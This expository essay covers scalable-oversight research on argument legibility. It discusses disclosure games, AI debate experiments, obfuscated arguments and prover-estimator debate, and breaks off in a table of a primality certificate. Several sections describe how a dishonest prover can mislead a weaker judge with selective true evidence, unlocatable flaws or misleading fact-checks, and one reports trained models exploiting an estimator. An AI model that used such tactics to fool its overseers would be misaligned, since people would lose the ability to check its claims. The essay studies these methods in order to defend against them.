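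Of these questions, the ones about justification are closest to what a judge does, so the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that adding levels will make an argument easier to check. The complaint about jumping around suggests this may be because dividing a proof into levels can reduce the work within each step but add the work of finding its premises. The test was also hard on the format, since the students were new to it and answered soon after reading. Some reviewers of the study also thought that one of the proofs, from Leron's own article, was needlessly complex.

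Software that displays the links between steps has had mixed results. Fuller and colleagues describe an earlier test of *e-proofs*, which highlight those links and explain them on request. Students who used them did no better than those who read the same proof as ordinary text, and worse than those who saw it in a lecture.

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) lets readers test each step of a proof on numbers they choose. A language model translates the written proof into Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, and the software runs the translation on the reader's number. One example is the theorem that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x greater than 2. If a reader enters 2, x² − 1 is 3, which is prime, and the display marks the steps that fail. Readers can also select a claim to see which steps it depends on.

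In a study with 16 participants, those who used these features answered questions about the proof more accurately and in more detail than those who had the written proof and a chatbot. The software works only for fairly simple proofs about numbers, and the study did not separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the links between steps. Like Fuller and colleagues, Kambhamettu and colleagues tested how well people understood a proof, so it is unknown whether the participants would have noticed an invalid step.

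## Reliance on facts the judge can verify independently

Another candidate definition is that an argument is legible if it rests on facts that the judge can verify independently. This covers the argument's starting premises, which the judge cannot establish by checking its steps, however small they are.

### Facts and testimony

An *independently verifiable fact* is a leaf that the judge can confirm without trusting the prover, for example by looking up a quotation, running a program, repeating a measurement or doing a sum. *Testimony* is a leaf that the judge accepts on the prover's word. The claim that 83 × 97 = 8051 is a verifiable fact for anyone who can multiply. "I tried every prime up to 89 and none of them divides 8053" is testimony, though the judge can avoid relying on it by repeating the divisions.

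The judge needs to be independent only of the prover. A judge who looks up the primes in a printed table trusts whoever printed it, which is harmless if the prover had no part in making the table. If the prover supplies the table, the judge is again relying on the prover's testimony.

A check often confirms less than it seems to. Finding a quotation in a film review shows that the reviewer wrote those words, but they may not describe the film fairly, and the rest of the review may change their meaning. Running a program on one input shows only what it does with that input.

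Whether a leaf is a fact or testimony depends on what the judge can check. A judge with a computer can verify what a program prints, while a judge without one may have to take the prover's word for it. A judge with time for only one check can verify any single leaf, but has to take the prover's word for the rest. Economists have worked out how much such a judge can learn from someone who wants to be believed.

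### A seller who cannot lie

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a seller who wants a customer to buy as much as possible. The seller can report or conceal each piece of data they have about the product. Reports can be vague but never false, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising.

In equilibrium, the seller discloses everything that matters to the buyer. Suppose the product's quality is 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability. If sellers always kept quiet, the buyer would expect a 2, so a seller with a 3 would do better to prove it. The buyer would then expect 1.5 from a silent seller, so a seller with a 2 would prove that too. Only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the buyer can infer that a silent seller has a 1. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

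Milgrom's proof instead starts from the seller's option to report the exact data. Because he has this option, he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the exact data would. A buyer who interprets reports correctly does not overestimate quality on average. Since the buyer's estimate is never too low and is not too high on average, it must match the estimate the exact data would give.

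This result needs strong assumptions:

- The seller cannot report anything false.
- The buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. As Milgrom points out, this amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- Reporting costs nothing, and the buyer can take in all the data.
- The buyer knows what the seller wants and assumes the worst about anything the seller leaves out.

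A weaker judge may be suspicious enough, but it usually can't tell what a prover has withheld, nor can it read everything the prover could disclose. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces of data. If the pieces are independent and identically distributed given the product's quality, there is an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the k most favourable. The buyer expects this and assumes each hidden piece is no better than the worst one shown.

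For example, suppose a prover has ten reviews of a restaurant and the judge has time to read only three. The prover shows two reviews with five stars and one with four. The judge can infer that the other seven have at most four stars, but they might all have four or all have one. A sceptical judge is not fooled on average, but still learns much less than it would from full disclosure.

### A listener with one check

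*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models a speaker who can lie freely and a listener who can check one aspect of the truth. In one example, a job candidate describes two previous jobs to an employer who has time to interview only one of the candidate's former bosses.

Suppose performance in each job is a score between 0 and 1, all pairs of scores are equally likely, and the employer wants to hire the candidate if the scores add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores what the candidate says can do no better than ask about the first job and hire if that score is at least 1/2. This rule gives the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

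The employer does better to ask the candidate to name a job with a score of at least 2/3, check that score, and hire only if the claim is true. The employer will still reject qualified candidates whose scores are both below 2/3, such as one with 0.6 in both jobs, and hire unqualified candidates who have one score of at least 2/3, such as one with 0.9 and 0.05. The first group makes up 1/18 of all candidates and the second makes up 1/9, so the employer misjudges 1/6 of them. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule has a lower error rate.

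The proof compares a qualified candidate with two unqualified ones, the first matching the qualified candidate's score in job 1 and the second matching it in job 2. Whenever the employer would hire the qualified candidate after checking job 1, the first unqualified candidate could get hired by making the same claims, and likewise for the second after a check of job 2. The employer can avoid both mistakes only by rejecting the qualified candidate, which is also a mistake. So under any rule, the error probabilities for these three candidates add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein sort the possible candidates into such groups of three, which gives the limit of 1/6.

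Sometimes the judge does best by choosing at random which fact to check. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses named different times for an event, and the judge can question only one of them. If each witness is equally likely to have named any of ten times, independently of the other, a judge who always accepts the claim is wrong 10% of the time. One witness's answer is no evidence of whether the two differ, but it can be used to test the lawyer. The judge asks the lawyer for both times, questions a witness picked at random, and accepts the claim only if the lawyer reported that witness's answer correctly. When the witnesses agree, the lawyer has to misreport at least one of them, so the judge catches the lie at least half the time. This lowers the error rate to 5%, the lowest possible.

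When there are two aspects, a random check of this kind never rejects an honest speaker with a justified request, and it accepts at most half of the unjustified ones. The listener can also reject everyone, which is better when few requests are justified. Glazer and Rubinstein show that for any such problem, at least one of these two rules keeps the error rate to 1/3 or less. For some problems no rule does better, even though the listener can check half of the relevant facts without error.

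### True facts and false conclusions

Under the best rule for the job candidates, the employer hires 5/9 of them, and one in five of those hired is unqualified. Every unqualified hire has proved a true fact. This is the problem of *selective evidence*, in which all the cited facts are true but the conclusion is false.

If an argument tree reaches a false conclusion from true facts, the fault lies in the step from the facts to the conclusion, which assumes that the prover has left out nothing important. For example, a prover could argue that 8051 is prime by listing smaller primes that don't divide it, but leave out 83, which does. The judge can catch the omission by checking the prover's divisions against a list of primes.

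The judge usually has no complete list of the evidence. Suppose a company runs 20 trials of a useless medicine, each with a 5% chance of a favourable result by luck. The company has a 64% chance of getting at least one favourable trial, and it can let the judge inspect every record from that trial. To see the problem, the judge would have to know about the other 19 trials, which those records do not mention. An argument that rests only on verifiable facts can therefore lead the judge to a false conclusion unless the judge can also verify that the evidence is complete.

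An opposing prover who knows about the other trials can produce one of them. Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that competition leads to full disclosure in games with verifiable messages if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. The result comes from Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, who also found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows enough about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition. For a decision-maker without these advantages, competition is not generally enough, though it is more likely to be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

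Debate sets the two sides' interests against each other, so the honest side has a motive to supply the missing fact, but it may be unable to. Two copies of one model may both be unaware of the other 19 trials. If the honest side knows the fact, it must also present it in a form the judge can check in the time available, which Ought's experts often could not do with film reviews.

An opponent can also mislead the judge with true facts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes how this can happen with BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks. An automated review flagged problems with the description or tests of 646 of them. One description implied that a series from 1 to 10 January should have ten entries, but the test required nine. A critic can truthfully say that a program that follows the description fails this test, and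 the judge can confirm it by running the test. But running the test does not show whether the test is right, and the failure counts against the program only if it is.

### Debates over hidden texts

Quotations give a judge verifiable facts about a text the judge cannot read in full, because software can confirm that a quotation appears in the text without showing the judge the rest. This made reading comprehension questions a natural early test of debate between language models. In these tests, only the debaters could see the passage, and debate was usually compared with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent.

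Elasky and colleagues review this work, including *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024). Debate could beat consultancy when the passage was hidden from the judge, because the debaters brought out evidence the judge lacked. The advantage weakened when the judge could read the passage, so some of the benefit seems to have come from the debaters finding evidence.

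### A critic for a judge who can see the problem

Elasky and colleagues studied a judge that has all the material but may be unable to assess it. A stronger model, the *proposer*, solved a problem and argued for its solution. Another copy of the same model, the *critic*, decided whether to agree and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, the solution and both sides' speeches. In the comparison condition, *open consultancy*, the proposer defended the same solution without a critic.

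The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. They checked programs against hidden tests and puzzle answers against a hidden target grid. They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, the average of one F1 score for "correct" verdicts and another for "incorrect" verdicts. The F1 score for "correct" combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that were right with the share of correct solutions that it identified, and the score for "incorrect" works the same way. A judge therefore cannot do well by accepting everything.

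The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, how much debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy, and how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own:

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Solved alone | Gain from debate in points (95% interval) | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
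| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five judges, mostly by reducing how often they accepted wrong solutions. These mistakes fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts with Gemini, from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus, and from 16.0% to 8.7% with the larger Qwen pair. The judges rejected correct solutions about as rarely as before.

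One programming problem shows how a critic can help. The task was to build a rooted tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s, where a subtree's size is the number of nodes in it, including its top node. The proposer's program declared the task impossible only if s was less than n (or too large), but the true minimum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge repeated the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the higher minimum, the judge worked it out again and constructed a test with n = 3 and s = 3. The judge rejected the program because it would attempt this case, even though the smallest possible sum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

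In another problem, the critic warned that a program failed when n was 0. The program printed 4 instead of 1. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied with a table stating that the program handled n = 0 separately and printed 1, but the program had no such line. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99, although tracing a few lines of code would have shown that the critic was right. Elasky and colleagues say that this judge treated the critic's objection as testimony to summarise instead of a claim to verify.

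They conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions must hold. A critic that is better at checking solutions than at finding them is not enough, because the stronger model had this advantage in all five pairs and debate still failed in two. In those two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge alone at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked less often once a critic had spoken. Because both conditions failed together, we cannot tell from five pairs how much each one matters or separate their effects from that of general ability.

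The figures for checking are also less reliable than those for accuracy. Another language model read the transcripts and decided whether the judge had done its own checking, and no human reviewed a sample of its decisions. A judge can appear to check and still get the facts wrong. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge overruled them because it thought one line would cause a bug, which the preceding line prevented.

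Where debate helped, removing the rebuttals and showing judges only the solution and the critic's first message left the verdict unchanged in 94–99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pair, this shorter version cost about 2 cents per problem instead of 6. Longer advocacy without a critic did not help. With two independent consultants on the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly and the smaller one got worse.

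Debate helped less when the judge did better without it. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own check. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's score under consultancy rose from 69.2 to 77.4, and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. When they kept the original instructions but used the 122B model as its own judge, the gain fell to 3.3 points. The score with debate hardly changed in either case.

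None of this tests soundness against a dishonest prover, because the proposer defended its own solution and the critic could take whichever side it thought right. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so the judges may have improved mostly by adopting the critic's better opinion. A judge that does this will do badly if the critic lies. Rebuttals might also matter more with a lying critic, because the honest side would need a chance to answer false objections.

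In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal ran pilot debates on mathematics and found that models often reached the right answer through illogical steps, even on recent olympiad problems. A critic could therefore prove that a step was wrong without showing that the answer was wrong. Code and puzzles suited debate because one failing input or one wrong cell is enough to refute a solution.

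### When a few checks make the judge worse

In a small experiment in 2026, a judge did worse when it had more access to facts, even though it could ignore what it learned. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about three fictional continents three times, with one copy arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The debaters had a page-long description of the continent, which the judge could not see. After reading a debate, the judge could ask a fact-checker, another copy of the model, a limited number of questions about whether the description supported a statement. The fact-checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

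The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39:

| Judge | No questions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

With the larger judge, a single question raised the number of dishonest wins from about 6 to 28, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise from about 59 to 68 with the smaller judge could well be due to chance.

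The debates were the same whatever the judge was allowed to ask, so the extra losses must have come from how the judges used the answers. The larger judge's new mistakes mostly began with a wrong or misleading reply. In one case, it asked whether the description stated that a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but did not say whether anyone had disputed it. The fact-checker should have replied "not addressed" but answered "no", which made an honest debater's roughly true statement look false. The smaller judge more often asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater because the fact-checker had confirmed the claim.

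These results come from older, fairly weak models, and a better fact-checker might remove many of the larger judge's mistakes. The judge also had no other knowledge of the invented continents that could help it notice a bad reply. But the smaller judge's mistake could happen even with an accurate fact-checker. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener benefits from one check because the rule selects either a fact that bears on the decision or a random claim from a set that must all be true. The Llama judges chose their own questions, and a dishonest debater can give them many true statements to choose from.

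## Whether a flaw in a long argument can be found

A judge who lets the prover influence which statements to check may end up checking only true ones. Choosing steps at random removes that influence. But if the judge has time to check only a few steps of a long argument, a random choice will usually miss a single flaw, even if every step is small and self-contained.

### Five checks out of 24

In the false argument that 8051 is prime, only one of the 24 divisions is wrong. A judge who redoes five divisions, chosen at random, has a 5/24 chance (about 21%) of including the wrong one. For a 95% chance, the judge must redo 23 of the 24, which saves only one division.

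More generally, suppose an argument has n steps, m of them flawed, and the judge checks k different steps at random without misjudging any. The chance of finding at least one flaw is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the proportion of possible selections that contain no flawed step. With one flaw, the formula reduces to k/n. If six of the 24 divisions were wrong, five checks would find at least one of them 80% of the time.

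When a judge checks random steps of a long argument, the chance of finding a flaw depends much more on the share of steps that are flawed than on the argument's length. If 1% of the steps are flawed, about 300 random checks will find a flaw 95% of the time, whether the argument has a million steps or a billion. If only one step in a million is flawed, 300 checks will find it 0.03% of the time. One invalid step can be enough to reach a false conclusion, so a dishonest prover has no reason to include more.

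In a debate, an honest debater who knows which claims are false can find the flaw without relying on luck. The debater names the half of the argument that contains the flaw, then the half of that half, and so on, which narrows a million steps to a single step in 20 rounds. The method fails if the debater doesn't know which half contains the flaw.

### Flaws that neither debater can locate

Barnes and Christiano encountered this failure after changing their debate rules to deal with evasion, ambiguity and misleading implications. A dishonest debater could still use an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false claim with a few flawed steps that neither side can locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so the honest one knows there is a flaw somewhere. But each step looks almost certainly correct, and the honest debater can only reply that any of them has a small chance of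 being wrong.

A judge could ignore such arguments if they looked different from honest ones. The trouble is that a dishonest opponent can make the same vague complaint about a correct argument:

| | Correct argument, dishonest opponent | Obfuscated argument, honest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| What the prover claims | A flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument | The same |
| What the opponent claims | There is probably a flaw, but nobody can say where | The same |
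| What the judge finds on checking a step | It is correct | It is almost always correct |

The judge would have to check a large part of the argument to tell these cases apart. If there were enough resources for that, the debate would add nothing, because the debaters could write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored when they wrote. Mathematicians know it is composite because some tests can show this without finding factors. By Fermat's little theorem, dividing 2^(p − 1) by p leaves a remainder of 1 for any prime p greater than 2. Dividing 2^8050 by 8051, for example, leaves 2274, so 8051 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 83 and 97.

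In the illustration, the honest debater argues that RSA-2048 is composite by running such a test and proving that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater argues that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, apart from the number itself. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. Anyone who could reliably tell whether a given range contains a prime factor could keep narrowing the range until they found one. The dishonest debater can also claim that the proof of the test's reliability has an error somewhere.

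Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the proof about the test would be easy to find, so the opponent's failure to name one is evidence that there is none. Factors of a 617-digit number are so hard to find that failing to name one isn't evidence that none exist. A reader of their post also asked why the judge couldn't verify the whole honest argument, which is far shorter than a search for factors.

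### The physics debates

Debates between people about physics puzzles provide evidence of a more serious problem. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. They published argument trees for three of these questions, about an iceberg in a tub, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and they saw no easier way to find it than to examine every claim.

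The honest arguments weren't clearly safer. Two trees already had about 30 claims each when they were less than half filled in. The debaters' largest disagreement about any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to favour the honest side. Doubts this small can decide the outcome because they accumulate over 30 claims.

Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might identify an obfuscated argument, but honest arguments can have both. One is that the argument is long and depends on many claims at once. The other is that it differs from the reasoning that led the debater to the answer. An expert may have used a shortcut learned from experience that a layperson can't check, and so has to write a longer argument without it. The skill behind the shortcut may not help much in finding a mistake in the longer argument.

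An expert may still find an obfuscated argument suspicious, but Barnes says in the discussion below the post that this doesn't help if the expert can't explain the suspicion to the judge. A physicist who has solved many similar problems might feel that an approach will make things messy, but the judge can't check that feeling.

These debates show that the problem can occur, but not how often. Barnes and Christiano give no success rate for obfuscated arguments and did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. Obfuscation was less clearly helpful in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater had many other tactics. AI models might also be better or worse than people at constructing such arguments or finding the mistakes in them.

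### When a few checks are enough

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may still verify arguments too large for an unaided person to check, but that these arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training. A judge who can make only a few checks can trust an argument only if it meets one of three conditions.

It may be short enough. When k is close to n, the judge will probably find even a single flaw.

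A long argument is *robust* if its conclusion survives errors in a small share of its steps, so that a false conclusion requires many flaws. Suppose a prover runs 101 tests, each of which gives the right answer if done correctly, and reports that most of them support a claim. If the claim is false, at least 51 of the reports must be wrong, and a judge who repeats five tests chosen at random will find a wrong report at least 97% of the time. The judge shouldn't reject the claim because of one wrong report, since a single error may not change the majority. Ordinary proofs are not robust in this way, but complexity theorists can rewrite them as *probabilistically checkable proofs*, a format in which any supposed proof of a false claim has errors in many places.

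The remaining possibility is that the argument is long and fragile but its opponents reliably find flaws in arguments of that kind. Suppose the judge initially thinks an argument is as likely to be flawed as not, and the opponent fails to find a flaw. If the opponent finds existing flaws 95% of the time, the probability that the argument is flawed falls from 50% to about 5%. If the opponent finds them only 5% of the time, it falls to about 49%. The judge therefore needs to know how good the opponent is at finding flaws in this kind of argument, and the argument itself may not show this. In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater can hope to win only by convincing the judge of how likely the opponent was to find a flaw.

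Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument short or robust enough to meet the first two conditions. To oversee a system that makes such decisions, people would need either a class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws or a reason to trust what the system has learned from data without checking each answer. Amplification faces a similar problem, because a person may split a question into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer.

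### Prover-estimator debate

Another approach is to stop requiring the honest side to find the flaw. The earlier protocol in Brown-Cohen (2024), *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, keeps that requirement but makes the honest side's task manageable. The honest strategy needs a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, even if the dishonest strategy uses exponentially many. But the honest debater must still be able to work through the whole argument in a form that people can judge.

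Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol, developed with Georgios Piliouras, that avoids this requirement. The prover, Alice, makes an argument, and the estimator, Bob, says how likely each of her claims is to be true. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob estimates the probability that it is. A random draw with that probability selects "true" or "false", and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
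2. Alice bets that Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probability of each subclaim, given the answers to the subclaims before it.
4. The judge works out what these estimates imply about the claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier estimate. Alice gains if the earlier estimate was wrong in the direction she bet on and loses if it was wrong in the other direction. A bet of "about right" pays nothing.
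5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the new claim.
6. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the claim is true and uses this verdict, instead of new estimates from Bob, to settle Alice's bet.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so a gain in a late round can outweigh all of Alice's earlier losses.

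To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, but neither debater has any idea which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to challenge one of them and would choose a true one nine times out of ten. In this protocol, he can give the first subclaim a probability of 90%, the second a probability of 8/9 if the first is true, and so on, down to 0% for the last if the other nine are all true. These estimates imply that the ten subclaims can't all be true, which agrees with his estimate of 0% for the main claim.

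Alice can bet that 90% is too low for the first subclaim. She will be right nine times out of ten, but Bob's error will be only 0.1 in those cases. When she is wrong, his error will be 0.9. Her gains and losses are proportional to the error, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and Bob has made her lie unprofitable without finding the false subclaim.

Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a code change that puts all the logic into one giant function. The reviewer can be fairly sure the function has bugs, even if neither the reviewer nor the programmer knows where they are.

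### Why the argument must be stable

Bob can also use small doubts dishonestly. Suppose Alice argues for a true claim that depends on ten true subclaims, and Bob gives the claim a probability of 20%. He can give each subclaim about 85%, because 0.85^10 is about 0.20. If Alice divides one of these into ten more, he can give each of those 98.4%. His estimates stay consistent, but his error shrinks from 80 percentage points to less than 2 in two rounds. Alice may have very little to gain when the judge finally compares one of his estimates with the truth.

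To prevent this, Alice needs a *stable* argument. Let ε be a small error and ρ a number less than 1. An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by less than ε, whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims, changes the probability of the main claim by less than ρ × ε.

For example, suppose a claim follows from any two of three subclaims, all of them true. If Bob gives each subclaim 90%, the implied probability of the main claim is 97.2%. An error of 10 points in each subclaim leads to an error of 2.8 points in the main claim, so the argument is stable for ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2. If the main claim needed all three subclaims, its probability would be 72.9%, an error of 27.1 points.

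If the argument is stable, Bob can't give the main claim a 20% probability and estimate every subclaim almost correctly without contradicting himself. If he is wrong by more than ε about a subclaim, Alice chooses it for the next round, where he has the same problem. Eventually his estimates conflict with each other or with the judge's verdict, and by then the stakes are high enough for Alice to recover her earlier losses.

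*Completeness* therefore requires Alice to have a stable argument and to be able to answer its subclaims correctly, while *soundness* requires neither. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy whose estimates she can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. She can't predict the direction of his errors, so her expected reward for lying is close to zero. If Alice knows a true answer but has only an unstable argument for it, the protocol may fail to reward her for giving it, but it doesn't reward her for lying instead. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

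These guarantees concern the debaters' incentives and do not ensure that the judge can tell who is right in every debate. The proof of soundness shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, but it uses the correct answers to construct that strategy, so it can't be used to train him. The computation he needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so Alice is allowed to offer only a few at a time.

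Bob must also have access to the same knowledge as Alice. In a comment below the post, Irving says that the debaters in the proof can call a shared set of functions, which corresponds to using the same or similar models. If Alice were a much stronger model, she might be able to make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

A revised version of the protocol lets an error in the subclaims grow in the main claim by a factor of up to ρ, which can exceed 1. If all three subclaims in the example are true, ρ is 1.5 when the main claim needs any two of them and 3 when it needs all three. But the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With ten rounds, ρ^d is about 58 when ρ is 1.5 and about 59,000 when ρ is 3.

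A tree that splits into three branches at each of ten levels has 3^10, or about 59,000, leaves. When an argument depends on every subclaim, finding one flaw with the revised protocol is therefore roughly as hard as it is for a judge who chooses branches at random.

### How many true claims have stable arguments

In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The 2025 definition of stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the post that introduced obfuscated arguments. She also mentioned a possible counterexample from Christiano, in which a model that learns to translate without supervision might translate correctly but have no compact, stable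 argument for its translation.

Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked whether the result should matter more, since it confines the problem to completeness. Barnes answered that she had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem. A judge could already achieve soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then also reject honest arguments that look the same.

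Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He said earlier experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he and his colleagues hoped for more studies with people and datasets that test obfuscation directly. Barnes accepted that the problem might be rarer than her debates suggested. The honest debaters could perhaps have made their arguments more stable by using more independent lines of evidence.

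Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever the claims at its base have enough independent pieces of evidence. Their construction takes a majority vote among these pieces, following a method von Neumann used for error correction. But according to the post, the work "does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice". Another question in the post is whether a human judge given three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

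An unreviewed forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, analyzes evidence whose errors are not independent. Suppose 101 pieces of evidence each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that most of the pieces are wrong is far below one in a billion. If all 101 rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, however many pieces the prover adds. A judge who knows only how often each piece is wrong can't distinguish these cases. With a correlation of 0.01 between errors, any number of pieces is worth at most 100 independent ones by the note's measure of effective sample size. Spot checks help only if they test the shared assumption.

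*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a later theoretical paper, presents a simpler protocol with a stronger, worst-case guarantee that honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The protocol applies to exactly the same class of sufficiently stable problems as prover-estimator debate.

There is also little evidence that models can learn to play the game as the theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model, one as prover and one as estimator, on questions about long passages. Larger models supplied the verdicts at the leaves. The trained models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play rather than debating truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, and not just to the models' size.

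The experiment can't settle that, because the models were so small that the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts, whereas the original protocol rewards it for beating the prover. The results provide little evidence about arguments whose flaws nobody can locate, because the larger models could read the passages and judge the claims directly.

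Pfau suggests a more direct way to find out how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of theorem X, and a judge who could not see it would decide whether the proof uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater could offer a different, correct proof, so checking that proof's steps would not settle the question. The debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clear. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence for such a judgement would look like.

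## Whether legibility belongs to the argument or depends on the judge

Stability, as Brown-Cohen and Irving define it, is a fact about the argument alone. Step size, measured by effort, varies with the person who does the checking. Soundness, in Kirchner and colleagues' definition, also varies with the family of provers that might have written the argument. Behind these differences are three positions on what legibility is:

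- It is a property of the argument, like its length.
- It is a relation between an argument and a judge.
- It is a relation between an argument and a judge that also names a budget of time and effort and a class of provers.

### The case for each position

Formal proof best supports the view that legibility belongs to the argument. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) sets out David Hilbert's definition, from about a hundred years ago, of a proof as a sequence of formal statements in which each statement B is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Whether a sequence meets this definition doesn't depend on who reads it, though a tired reader may misjudge it. Anyone who can compare strings of symbols can check the sequence without knowing the subject. If legibility is this kind of property, a writer can aim for it without knowing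 who the judge will be.

The second position starts from an overseer's need for a judge who accepts correct claims and rejects incorrect ones. A flawless derivation in German doesn't help a judge who reads only English. On this view, calling an argument legible is incomplete without saying which judge it is legible to.

According to the third position, whether an argument is legible depends on more than who the judge is. The same person may check a solution reliably in an hour but do no better than chance in 45 seconds. How far to trust the judge's verdict also depends on who might have written the argument, because a checking method that catches honest mistakes may fail against a prover who knows the method.

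### A short proof that 8053 is prime

The 24 divisions are not the only way to prove that 8053 is prime. The prover can instead give a *Pratt certificate*, the kind of short proof whose length Pratt bounded. It starts from the factorisation 8052 = 2² × 3 × 11 × 61. For each prime factor q of 8052, the prover raises 2 to the power 8052/q and gives the remainder on division by 8053:

| Prime factor q | Power of 2 | Remainder |
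|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2^4026 | 8052, which counts as −1 |
| 3 | 2^2684 | 3497 |
| 11 | 2^732 | 2180 |
| 61 | 2^132 | 6694 |

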